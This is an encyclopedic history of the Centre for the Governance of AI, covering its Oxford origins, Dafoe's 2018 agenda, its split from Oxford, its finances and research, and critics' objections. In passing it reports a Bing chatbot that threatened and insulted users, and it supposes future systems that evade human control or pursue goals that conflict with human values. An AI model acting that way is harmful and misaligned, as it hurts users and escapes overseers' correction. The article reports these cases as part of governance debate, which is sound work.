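# The Centre for the Governance of AI: from an Oxford research group to an independent institute

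## How the institute began at Yale and Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research institute that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and advises governments and companies on managing them. It left the University of Oxford in 2021 and now works mainly from London. GovAI's website describes its central focus as the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Most of its research addresses four questions: how developers can act responsibly, how governments can make them do so, what international coordination can contribute, and how decisions about access to computing power affect the outcome. It also runs fellowships and visitor programmes for people entering the field, and its alumni work in government, at think tanks and at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben Garfinkel, one of its first Oxford researchers, led it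 as of September 2025. Its founder, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page.

Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, uses "AI governance" for both the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI and the research and policy work that tries to make the outcome a good one. AI safety is the neighbouring technical field of building systems that behave as their makers intend. "Compute" is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a "frontier developer" is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An "evaluation" is a test of what a model can do or tends to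 do. For example, a tester might check whether a model can find a security flaw in a program, and separately whether it will exploit the flaw without being asked.

### Three groups and their dates

GovAI counts two earlier groups as its predecessors. Dafoe started the first, the Global Politics of AI Research Group, in 2016 at Yale, where he was an assistant professor of political science. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, a student thanks Dafoe for his "Global Politics of AI seminar" and thanks Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Baobao Zhang, among others, for their help. This confirms that Dafoe taught a seminar by that name at Yale, but the evidence for the research group itself and its starting date is GovAI's own account.

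While still at Yale, Dafoe gave a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation in which he divided the subject into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI governance. According to the abstract, *Governing the AI Revolution*, the world needs solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". Dafoe used "AI governance" only for the third part then, but he was soon using it for the whole field.

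In 2017 Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to set up its Governance of AI Program. For a while he held posts at both universities, and his slides for a workshop at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, list his affiliation as "Yale / FHI, Oxford". The main insider account of these years is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by a longtime FHI researcher who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It includes a photograph of nine people from the Program's launch: Dafoe, Garfinkel, Flynn, Leung, Zhang, Tanya Singh, Roxanne Heston, Laura Pomarius and FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Yale student thanks Dafoe and three of the others, which suggests that some of the same group moved with the subject from Yale to Oxford.

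The Program also grew out of an earlier centre at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, describes it as the main research programme to come out of Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The Future of Life Institute dates that centre to 2015, while Sandberg dates it to 2016.

GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year, but the change that year looks more like a new name than a new start. The title page of Dafoe's research agenda, dated 27 August 2018, uses the name "Centre for the Governance of AI", yet a footnote on the next page still lists most of his helpers as part of the "Governance of AI Program". Authors who include the Yale group date the founding to 2016, while those who mean the Centre under its present name date it to 2018. Sandberg starts with the Program in 2017.

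### The Future of Humanity Institute as host

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, so that philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists could work together on what Sandberg calls "big-picture questions for human civilization". It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and to the James Martin 21st Century School, an interdisciplinary body funded by the technology author James Martin. In its early years it employed three salaried researchers besides the director. By Sandberg's figures, about 60 per cent of its money up to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

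Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and roughly three times what FHI's three earlier sources had given in total during its first decade. Much of it went unspent because the Faculty was slow to hire and later stopped hiring. Still, Dafoe's Program started just as FHI had money to grow, and it became FHI's largest team. At its peak FHI had around 40 staff. GovAI left in 2021, and the university closed FHI in April 2024.

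FHI, a philosophy institute, became a home for political scientists who study AI because of its work on existential risk, meaning the ways in which humanity could go extinct early or permanently lose its long-term potential. FHI's first big project had been on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that far surpass human abilities and the difficulty of controlling them. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was writing the book.

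The move from safety to governance came from a problem that safe design alone could not solve. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. If the first to finish takes everything, a team gains by giving up care for speed. A method for building safe systems does little good if teams have reasons to skip it. Sandberg explains the new programme in much the same way, saying that even if somebody solved the technical problem, getting developers to use the solution would remain a separate task for people who study firms, states and treaties.

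### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe circulated a first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 the following summer. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe 2018) defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Dafoe wrote most of the text. The people he thanks include Bostrom, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, so he developed the agenda in conversation with funders and AI developers as well as academics.

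Dafoe names four routes to catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship nearly impossible to overthrow. AI could upset the military balance between great powers and start a war, perhaps a nuclear one. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. Competition could gradually erode those values, as each actor gives up more of what it cares about to keep up. He treats all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Markets handle such harms badly, and he concludes that the right institutions are close to necessary and sufficient for avoiding them.

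The research falls into three clusters, which Dafoe compares to the work of building a city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI will be able to do, when, and at what cost, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. One question is how much safety costs. If developers can prevent catastrophe for an extra 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of a system, ordinary incentives and some muddling through may be enough. If safety costs more than the system itself, Dafoe expects the governance problem to be much harder and perhaps to need radical new institutions. In 2018 nobody knew which was true.

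If governing AI is like planning a city, *AI politics* concerns the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from it. Dafoe asked, for example, whether a race between AI developers becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. If it does, the leader has a safety argument for keeping its methods secret, even though AI researchers usually publish openly. Dafoe thought it plausible that close races are more dangerous but asked whether the idea was robust, citing in a footnote an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

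*Ideal governance* covers the system people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe asks which values such a system should serve and which institutions could put them into practice. He suggests that people might commit now to sharing the wealth that AI creates, while nobody yet knows who will own it. He also sees a conflict central to any such system, because preventing the worst uses of AI may take central control or extensive surveillance, and a tyrant could use the same powers. He calls this the least developed of the three clusters, both in his document and in the field.

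Dafoe acknowledged the agenda's gaps. He focused on extreme risks and gave less space to moderate harms and to benefits, partly because markets already attend to benefits. It was also partly because his intended readers, many of them in the effective altruism movement, cared most about extreme stakes. He declined to rank the questions. The section on near-term security problems, such as AI-assisted hacking, is little more than a reading list. The agenda treats compute mainly as an input for forecasting progress and only briefly mentions that states or firms might deny others access to it. It also has no separate section on what a government should do next. In slides from the following year, Dafoe (2019) added "Policy" as a fourth heading, for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term steps. GovAI's later work on regulation belongs largely under that heading.

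### A speculative premise

All of this assumed that AI might transform the world within decades. Dafoe wrote that AI would probably become superhuman at most important tasks within the century. He put the chance of AI transforming wealth or power on the scale of the nuclear revolution, or even the industrial one, at about 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty. The odds came from a survey of AI researchers that he had carried out with Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and he warned readers against relying on them. The respondents had no record of accurate forecasting, and they were experts in building AI rather than in predicting its overall course. They had also given those odds for a more extreme event than the one Dafoe described, the arrival of AI better than all humans at all tasks.

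The AI of the time gave the premise little direct support. In 2018, a trained system could solve one kind of problem but could not apply the skill far beyond it. Programs beat the best humans at some games but failed on Winograd schemas, short sentences that a reader can interpret only with common sense. Dafoe reported all this himself, along with the mainstream expectation that progress would stay gradual and uneven. He argued for starting early because there was a modest chance of something enormous and hardly any scholars were working on it. In his NIPS slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe answers the charge of alarmism by arguing that people who study a risk need only think that attention could reduce it, not that it is likely.

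Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision", and he thinks the growth of AI since then has partly vindicated the institute. He has a good case on the pace of progress, and later surveys of AI researchers have found shorter timelines. But faster progress is much weaker evidence that any of Dafoe's four catastrophes will follow.

### The group's reputation by 2021

The survey behind those odds was also the group's first widely noticed work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in its newsletter that Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, had ranked the survey 16th among the most discussed academic papers of 2017 in any field. In 2018, a workshop that FHI had organised led to a report on malicious uses of AI, with authors from several other institutions. The same year, Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI strategy, and in 2019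 Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of American public opinion on AI.

Several later papers took up questions from the agenda. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe, proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits. This gave Dafoe's idea of early commitments a legal form. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The agenda had recommended studying this case. Markus Anderljung and colleagues worked on the newer practice of requiring AI researchers to discuss the wider social effects of their work.

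The group also sought out officials. By early 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* page listed talks at events involving the German foreign office, the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress. The list is evidence of access, but it gives little indication of whether anyone acted on the group's advice.

The work on cooperative AI, the study of how to build systems that help people and other machines cooperate, had the clearest financial result. Dafoe raised early versions of the idea in the agenda, asking whether AI could mediate disputes, find deals that strangers would otherwise miss, or help rivals keep promises by monitoring agreements and writing commitments into self-executing contracts. According to GovAI, its research on the framework led to the creation of a $15 million philanthropic foundation. GovAI's statement doesn't include the donor's name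 or the date, and the claim that the research led to the gift rests on GovAI's word.

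## Leaving Oxford and growing as a nonprofit

GovAI's staff said at the time that the Centre left Oxford because its director, Allan Dafoe, took another job. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He had earlier held posts at Yale and Oxford at once, but Oxford told the group that he could not combine his post there with one at DeepMind. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment, so the staff decided to turn the Centre into a nonprofit.

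The staff had already been considering a nonprofit for people who work on AI governance because of its effects on the far future. They expected it to need much less administration than a university centre, and it could take on work that universities don't usually do. The group had also outgrown Oxford, since most of its members worked at companies, think tanks and other universities.

The original plan was for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader of the new organisation while working at DeepMind. By the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel, a member of the group since its Yale days, was running it as acting director, and Dafoe had become president, advising and taking part in some of the research. This change reduced the potential for conflicts of interest.

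GovAI announced on 28 October 2021 that it was "relaunching as a nonprofit". It had a core team of ten, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, and 18 affiliates who mostly worked elsewhere. The staff planned a conference and student prizes alongside their research and fellowships, and they were ready to drop whatever did not seem to work. For the time being they stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI. Garfinkel led the new nonprofit while keeping his university job as a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team.

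### Three years under a sponsor

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 "in order to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit", according to its website, but did not become one until 2024. Section 501(c)(3) is the part of the US tax code that covers charities. Most short histories date GovAI's independence to 2021, and *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives June of that year.

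Between leaving Oxford and becoming independent, GovAI had a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives a project's donations, employs its staff and is legally responsible for it because the project is not a legal entity itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, took on the role in 2021 as a temporary measure. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the sponsor it left in 2024 was Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that by then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

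GovAI has been independent of Oxford since 2021 and a legal body in its own right since 2024. Companies House, the British register of companies, lists 7 August 2024 as its incorporation date (*Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is consistent with the 2024 date, as it describes 2025 as the institute's first full year as an independent organisation.

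Leaving Oxford ended the university's control over the Centre's hiring and money, but did not give GovAI full control of them. GovAI's sponsor, Effective Ventures, handled much of the day-to-day administration and had the final legal say over what the group did. GovAI also had a five-person advisory board, including Dafoe, which could make recommendations but had no legal power over the organisation.

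In 2024 GovAI took over its own operations, and the advisory board became a board of directors with a duty to oversee the institute. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, both original advisers, left the board at that point. Jeffrey Ding, who had written the group's 2018 study of China's AI strategy, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, replaced them. They joined Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner, who had all been advisers since 2021. By August 2025 GovAI listed Dafoe, its founder, only as an affiliate.

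The institute's main office is in England, but its legal parent is an American charity. The charity controls a British company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits because such a company has no shareholders to pay. Two of the three members of the British company's board, Markus Anderljung and Paul Harding, are employees, and Ord is the third. That would be a weak check on management if the company stood alone, but the American charity's five directors, none of whom is on the staff, have the final say.

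80,000 Hours (2025), which gives career advice, also left Effective Ventures. It announced its exit in December 2023 and completed it in 2025. As GovAI did, it set up two new legal entities to make the move. GovAI's departure probably reflected both its own growth and a wider change at its sponsor.

### University or independent institute

The best argument for leaving Oxford is what happened to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). By FHI's account, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money and hiring staff from 2020 onwards. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. This is only FHI's side of the dispute, since it blames "administrative headwinds" and does not give the Faculty's reasons. Whoever was right, the Faculty was able to wind down an institute that had received a single grant of more than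 £13 million.

GovAI's staff did not mention the hiring freeze among their reasons for leaving, but it had begun the year before and would presumably have affected a centre inside FHI. By the start of 2024, the year FHI closed, GovAI had about 20 full-time staff, whom it probably could not have hired under the freeze.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a research group that does work similar to GovAI's from within the university. Robert Trager, who led GovAI's work on strategic modelling when it relaunched, co-directs the Initiative. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, lists him as both co-director of the Initiative and GovAI's International Governance Lead. Ord is a senior researcher at the Initiative and serves on GovAI's board.

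The Initiative also reaches the kind of people GovAI wants to reach. ITU thanks Trager and his team for their advice and support throughout the planning of a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. In September 2026, two weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, Miro Plueckebaum of the Initiative spoke on a panel in Washington about what AI governance needs. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Neither example proves much about influence, but both show that a group can stay at Oxford and still find an audience among officials.

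The two cases suggest that a group's host within the university matters more than the university itself. FHI ran into trouble with the philosophy faculty. The Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which exists to support research across disciplines and whose predecessor funded much of FHI's early work. GovAI might have done well there, but as far as the staff's explanation shows, nobody offered it that choice.

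The rule that pushed GovAI out of Oxford also protected researchers from a conflict of interest, by barring them from working for an AI company while employed by the university. As a nonprofit, GovAI could keep Dafoe as president while DeepMind paid his salary. Some people will see this flexibility as a gain because they think an institute learns a great deal from being close to developers, but others will worry that it could affect the institute's judgment.

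The promised saving on administration was partly temporary. GovAI's sponsor had handled many administrative tasks, much as a university usually handles payroll and legal work for its research groups, but after the split GovAI had to do them itself. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024. In 2025 it set up a personnel team and went through its first audit, which covered the 2024 accounts. It had a general counsel by the time it published its annual report, and it planned to hire a professional fundraiser because it relied on a fairly small number of donors.

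Interest in AI rose very quickly in these years, and a university group with permission to hire might have grown too, so GovAI's growth alone does not settle the argument over leaving Oxford. Independence did clearly give GovAI the freedom to choose how fast to hire and where to work.

### Staff, money and offices

GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, including researchers on visiting positions. FHI was roughly as large at its peak. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and GovAI expected to enlarge it by another quarter to a half in 2026.

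Spending grew faster than the number of staff, rising 96 per cent from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. About 60 per cent went on staff in both years, so staff costs rose from roughly $3.6 million to $7.1 million. These costs include payments to fellows, whose numbers more than doubled. The share spent on facilities and equipment rose from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, or from roughly $0.6 million to $2.4 million. Some of that was the one-off cost of fitting out a new office, so regular costs grew somewhat less than total spending. These are GovAI's own figures.

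GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and took an office in King's Cross, a central district with fast trains to several cities. It hoped to have a larger pool of people to hire, be nearer policymakers and form closer links with other organisations. The move brought it closer to policymakers to some extent. In November 2025 the office hosted a discussion of the two years since the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The speakers included the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and Jade Leung, who had been at the launch of Dafoe's Oxford programme and was by then the prime minister's AI adviser.

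GovAI did comparatively little work with American policymakers in 2024. It ran its first fellowship in Washington in the autumn of 2025 and planned to open an office there the following year. On 13 November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that the office was open and that expanding in Washington had become one of its central goals. It hoped to increase its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years. It had also started a part-time course on AI policy for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three classes had graduated by November, and a fourth was due to graduate in December.

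By late 2026 the institute also had some staff in San Francisco. At its relaunch in 2021 it had described itself as "building a global research community", but its website now presents it as a think tank for decision-makers in government and industry, with most of its work on what AI means for security and the economy. Its topics include how armed forces and government agencies adopt AI, which Dafoe's 2018 agenda had treated mainly as a question of military balance and great-power war. The newest publications GovAI listed in November 2026 included one on when general-purpose AI might let drones operate by themselves in contested areas and another on an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI progress that would normally take years happens within months.

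GovAI has also begun to help start other organisations. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), a GovAI job notice from July, offers a one-year salaried position to people who want to found an organisation or project in AI governance and safety. They also get about $150,000 from partner funders to test their idea, and GovAI takes no stake in the result. Suggested projects include a group that quickly drafts standards for AI developers and one that places security engineers in hospitals and waterworks. If the founder wants to set up a nonprofit, GovAI will help find a fiscal sponsor. GovAI operated under one for its first three years outside Oxford.

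### The economics of AI

GovAI had an economics lead, Anton Korinek, when it relaunched in 2021, and economics has since become one of its main lines of research. Dafoe's 2018 agenda listed economic questions, but the newer work measures AI's effects on jobs and firms with data that did not exist then.

In 2025 Benjamin Labaschin, Tyna Eloundou, GovAI's Sam Manning and two colleagues estimated how much of the work in American companies language models could affect. They combined earlier ratings of how much a model could help with each occupation's tasks with data on how many people each company employs in each occupation. A company that employs mostly programmers scores high, while one that employs mostly roofers scores low.

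On average, 17 per cent of the tasks in a company's workforce were directly exposed to language models, meaning that a model could help substantially with them. The figure was 47 per cent if the software that workers use included such models to some extent, which depends on what companies build and buy. Exposure does not mean that a worker will lose the job, or that anyone uses a model for the task today. Companies also differed more between broad categories of exposure than within them. According to the study, this suggests that building models into company systems may bring significant productivity gains.

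In another study, Daniel Schwarcz, Manning and four colleagues looked at what happens when people use the tools for legal work. They ran a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who works with which tool, so that differences in the results come from the tools and not from the people. They tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents and uses them in its answer, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

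According to GovAI, the tools raised productivity by between 34 and 140 per cent on most of the tasks in the trial. If productivity means output per hour, those tasks took between about two fifths and three quarters of the usual time. This is stronger evidence than the exposure ratings because it comes from people doing the work, but it is also narrower. The trial covered selected legal tasks, so it cannot show how much time a law firm would save over a year, when its lawyers also have to meet clients, wait for courts and check what the AI has written.

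Some of the economic work is about American policy questions. Companies from the United States have been considering the United Arab Emirates for data centres, which house AI chips. Amelia Michael of GovAI compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each country and found similar total costs. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more there and permits took longer.

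She concluded that low costs probably do not explain the companies' interest, which may have more to do with subsidies or the business deals that come with an investment. Michael called her estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates. Her model also left out the time needed to connect a very large site to the power grid. If connections take much longer in the United States, a company in a hurry might have good reason to build abroad even at the same cost.

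### Infrastructure for AI agents

AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI and elsewhere asked how outsiders could find out where people use such agents and for what. They examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In January 2025 Chan and seven co-authors included this work in a broader proposal for what they called agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world around them.

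The argument starts from a limit of alignment, the branch of AI safety that works on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose someone tells an agent to order goods with a stolen card. The agent's training may lead it to refuse, but the seller cannot see how the agent was trained and has no assurance that a person will answer for the order. A protocol that ties each agent to its user would help. Chan and his co-authors suggest building it on systems people already use to log in to websites, such as OpenID.

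The infrastructure would connect actions to particular agents and users, as in the example of the stolen card. It would also shape how agents interact with one another and with services, and help people detect harm and put it right. The paper compares it with HTTPS, the protocol that secures the connection between a browser and a website, and predicts that it will become just as indispensable once agents are common.

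The main difficulty is adoption. Fraudsters will not attach honest identifiers to their agents unless they have to, so the protocol protects only sellers who turn away agents without identifiers. Few sellers will do that while most honest customers' agents still lack them. Governments could solve this problem by supplying or requiring the infrastructure, and Chan wrote a separate analysis of what their role should be.

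Linking agents to people also reduces privacy. The more reliably a system does this, the more its operator can learn about what each person buys, reads and asks for. Chan and his colleagues had already discussed this problem in 2024, along with the risk that such measures would concentrate power. An identifier that a seller could check without learning the buyer's name would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to keep the name in case something went wrong.

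## What supporters and critics say about the institute

Ben Garfinkel justifies GovAI's work, which provides analysis and trained people, by arguing that governments and companies have to make decisions about AI but few employ enough people who understand it. He has opened three annual reports in a row with this argument. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), he wrote that institutions felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, had few concrete proposals to choose from and struggled to hire or train experts. A year later he wrote that they were making more important decisions while short of staff. In early 2026 he added that they often lack basic facts about the present, such as how much AI raises productivity or whether it makes any form of terrorism easier.

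People outside GovAI, including some who distrust groups like it, agree that government has too few staff with technical knowledge. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a critical account of privately funded AI experts in American government. Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that it had grown largely because of this shortage in Washington, though their agreement doesn't settle whether groups like GovAI should fill it.

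### The theory of impact

Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* was written mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. Dafoe argued that a chief executive, a general or a diplomat will at some point make an important decision about AI, and that research done beforehand produces assets that help that person decide well. These assets include written answers to questions, competent advisers, a shared view of the risks, and the credibility and contacts that get an expert a hearing.

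Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers. The model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what a useful result would look like. He thought it fit AI governance poorly, and estimated that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from other benefits, mostly the growth of a field of capable people. For technical AI safety he put more weight on the written product, though still less than half. He gave no calculation for either figure, so they indicate little more than how he ranked the two kinds of benefit.

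The two models lead to different advice for a foundation that wants to prepare for international control of military AI. Under the product model, the foundation pays someone to write a plan. Dafoe predicted that any plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much depends on the technology and politics of the moment. Under the field-building model, the foundation pays for people who have tried to write such plans and can adapt what they learned when governments ask.

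Dafoe's example is nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. When governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things Wells could not have known, such as bargaining between Washington and Moscow and the technical details of making a bomb. It also depended on a few individuals. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the talents of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost blocked it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the world needs a range of experts who can adapt their ideas and are trusted by the people making the decisions.

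He still advised researchers to concentrate on good papers, because writing them teaches people a subject and earns them a reputation. He also expected the product model to fit better as particular problems became urgent. That has happened to some extent. GovAI's researchers now comment on draft government standards and advise companies on their safety policies, where governments and companies need specific text soon.

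The theory is hard to test because, if nobody uses a paper, a supporter can always say that the real result was its author, who will prove useful later. A fair test would require tracking what these people did in their later jobs and judging whether they would have got those jobs without GovAI. Dafoe also counted it as a gain when research gave authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk. Critics whose main objection is that such people already have too much influence will see this as confirming their concern.

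### The present-harms objection

Many researchers who study AI's social effects object that attention to future catastrophes draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Both sides accept that AI is already harming people. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) defends attention to extinction but begins with harms that have already happened. The Dutch tax authority, using risk profiles created with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. An American health system's algorithm used past spending to measure how much care patients needed, and it discriminated against Black patients because less money had historically been spent on them.

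The objection is also about scarce political attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Congress may get "one shot" at regulating AI before it loses interest. If lawmakers use that chance on systems that don't exist yet, people harmed by existing ones may wait years for protection. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Rules on those subjects would also bind companies today, which gives them a reason to prefer talking about the future. Venkatasubramanian called the claims of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and said he had seen little basis for them.

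Critics also say money has skewed the debate. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier funded the Future of Humanity Institute, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, described this as covert influence. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concern about catastrophe. A separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowship, but Open Philanthropy was also GovAI's largest funder.

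Critics continued to make this complaint after the arguments of 2023. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. It thinks longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

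Some critics fault the philosophy itself. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, has denounced a "dangerous brand of AI safety" and the effective altruism movement's influence in Silicon Valley. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement, says its followers expect superintelligence to lead to either utopia or annihilation. Anyone who believes that will consider wrongful accusations of fraud minor by comparison, even if they ruin many families.

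British policy in 2023 gives the objection some support. In March, the government's white paper on AI mentioned existential risk only briefly, as a high-impact, low-probability risk. By September, ministers had set up a taskforce on frontier AI and said the coming summit would be about frontier systems. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the new emphasis a dangerous distraction and wanted the government to listen more to the communities that AI affects. British press reports counted GovAI among the Oxford groups arguing that AI could pose an existential risk.

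The shift is real, but its causes are hard to separate. ChatGPT had just made AI a public subject, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Attention to one risk also does not always reduce attention to others. According to GovAI's account of Britain's summit, the 28 countries there discussed misinformation as well as loss of control, and an American executive order that autumn directed agencies to manage a wide range of risks. The summit is fair evidence that extreme risks rose on the agenda, but weaker evidence that governments dropped other harms because of them.

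### Do the solutions overlap?

The usual reply is that people can work on both problems because many of the same measures help with both. Alan Chan, who later worked on AI agents at GovAI, and Jan Brauner made this case in their 2023 article, which traced present harms and possible extinction to two shared causes. The first is that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably do what people intend, as the health system's algorithm shows. The second is that competition pushes organisations to use AI before they have checked it, as Microsoft did with a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users.

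Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. Audits are their best example of a measure that could help with both present and future harms. Auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might also catch a future system that evades human control. Brauner and Chan conceded that work to reduce present harms sometimes differs from work to prevent extinction.

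GovAI's Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called for oversight of frontier AI and for efforts to reduce discrimination and protect workers. Another Lawfare article argues that lawmakers do not have to choose between addressing existing harms and existential risks, because serious harms of either kind require oversight at every stage from design to use. Disagreement over these concerns has nonetheless kept the two camps from working together. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes critics who dismiss existential fears as hype, and people worried about extinction who play down existing harms.

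A survey on GovAI's own publication list tests the claim of overlap. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 safety measures would reduce each of four risks, including harmful bias and discrimination and the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For each risk, more than 60 per cent agreed that reporting safety incidents, assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models before release would help. Few companies had fully tried these measures, so the survey shows only that experts expect the solutions to overlap.

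Dafoe's reply was broader. His 2019 slides list privacy, fairness, surveillance and job losses alongside the problem of aligning AI with human values. In his 2020 essay he argued that inequality and surveillance can raise the risk of a later catastrophe, much as smoking raises the risk of cancer. This gives longtermists a reason to care about inequality and surveillance, but only because they could lead to something worse. To a critic, the Dutch families matter whether or not their case makes a catastrophe more likely.

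GovAI's list of publications supports the reply only in part. Of the 36 items GovAI listed for 2025, none has a title that mentions discrimination, bias, privacy or surveillance. Four are about AI's effect on jobs and legal work, and three about sharing its benefits. Those on jobs deal with automation and productivity, and none of the titles suggests a study of abusive working conditions. The 2024 list is similar, with papers on income inequality, audits and libel by chatbots. Titles are a crude guide, however. The survey by Uuk and colleagues covers discrimination without mentioning it in the title.

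The claim about shared remedies is plausible, and GovAI works on some of them, but it does little research on discrimination or surveillance for their own sake. One could defend this as a division of labour, because other institutes specialise in those harms, including the AI Now Institute, where GovAI fellows have gone on to work. This defence is weaker if, as AlgorithmWatch says, the groups that specialise in those harms get much less money.

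### The case for a halt

Other critics think GovAI asks for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that was studying the dangers of superhuman AI long before GovAI existed. When an open letter in March 2023 asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months, Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger.

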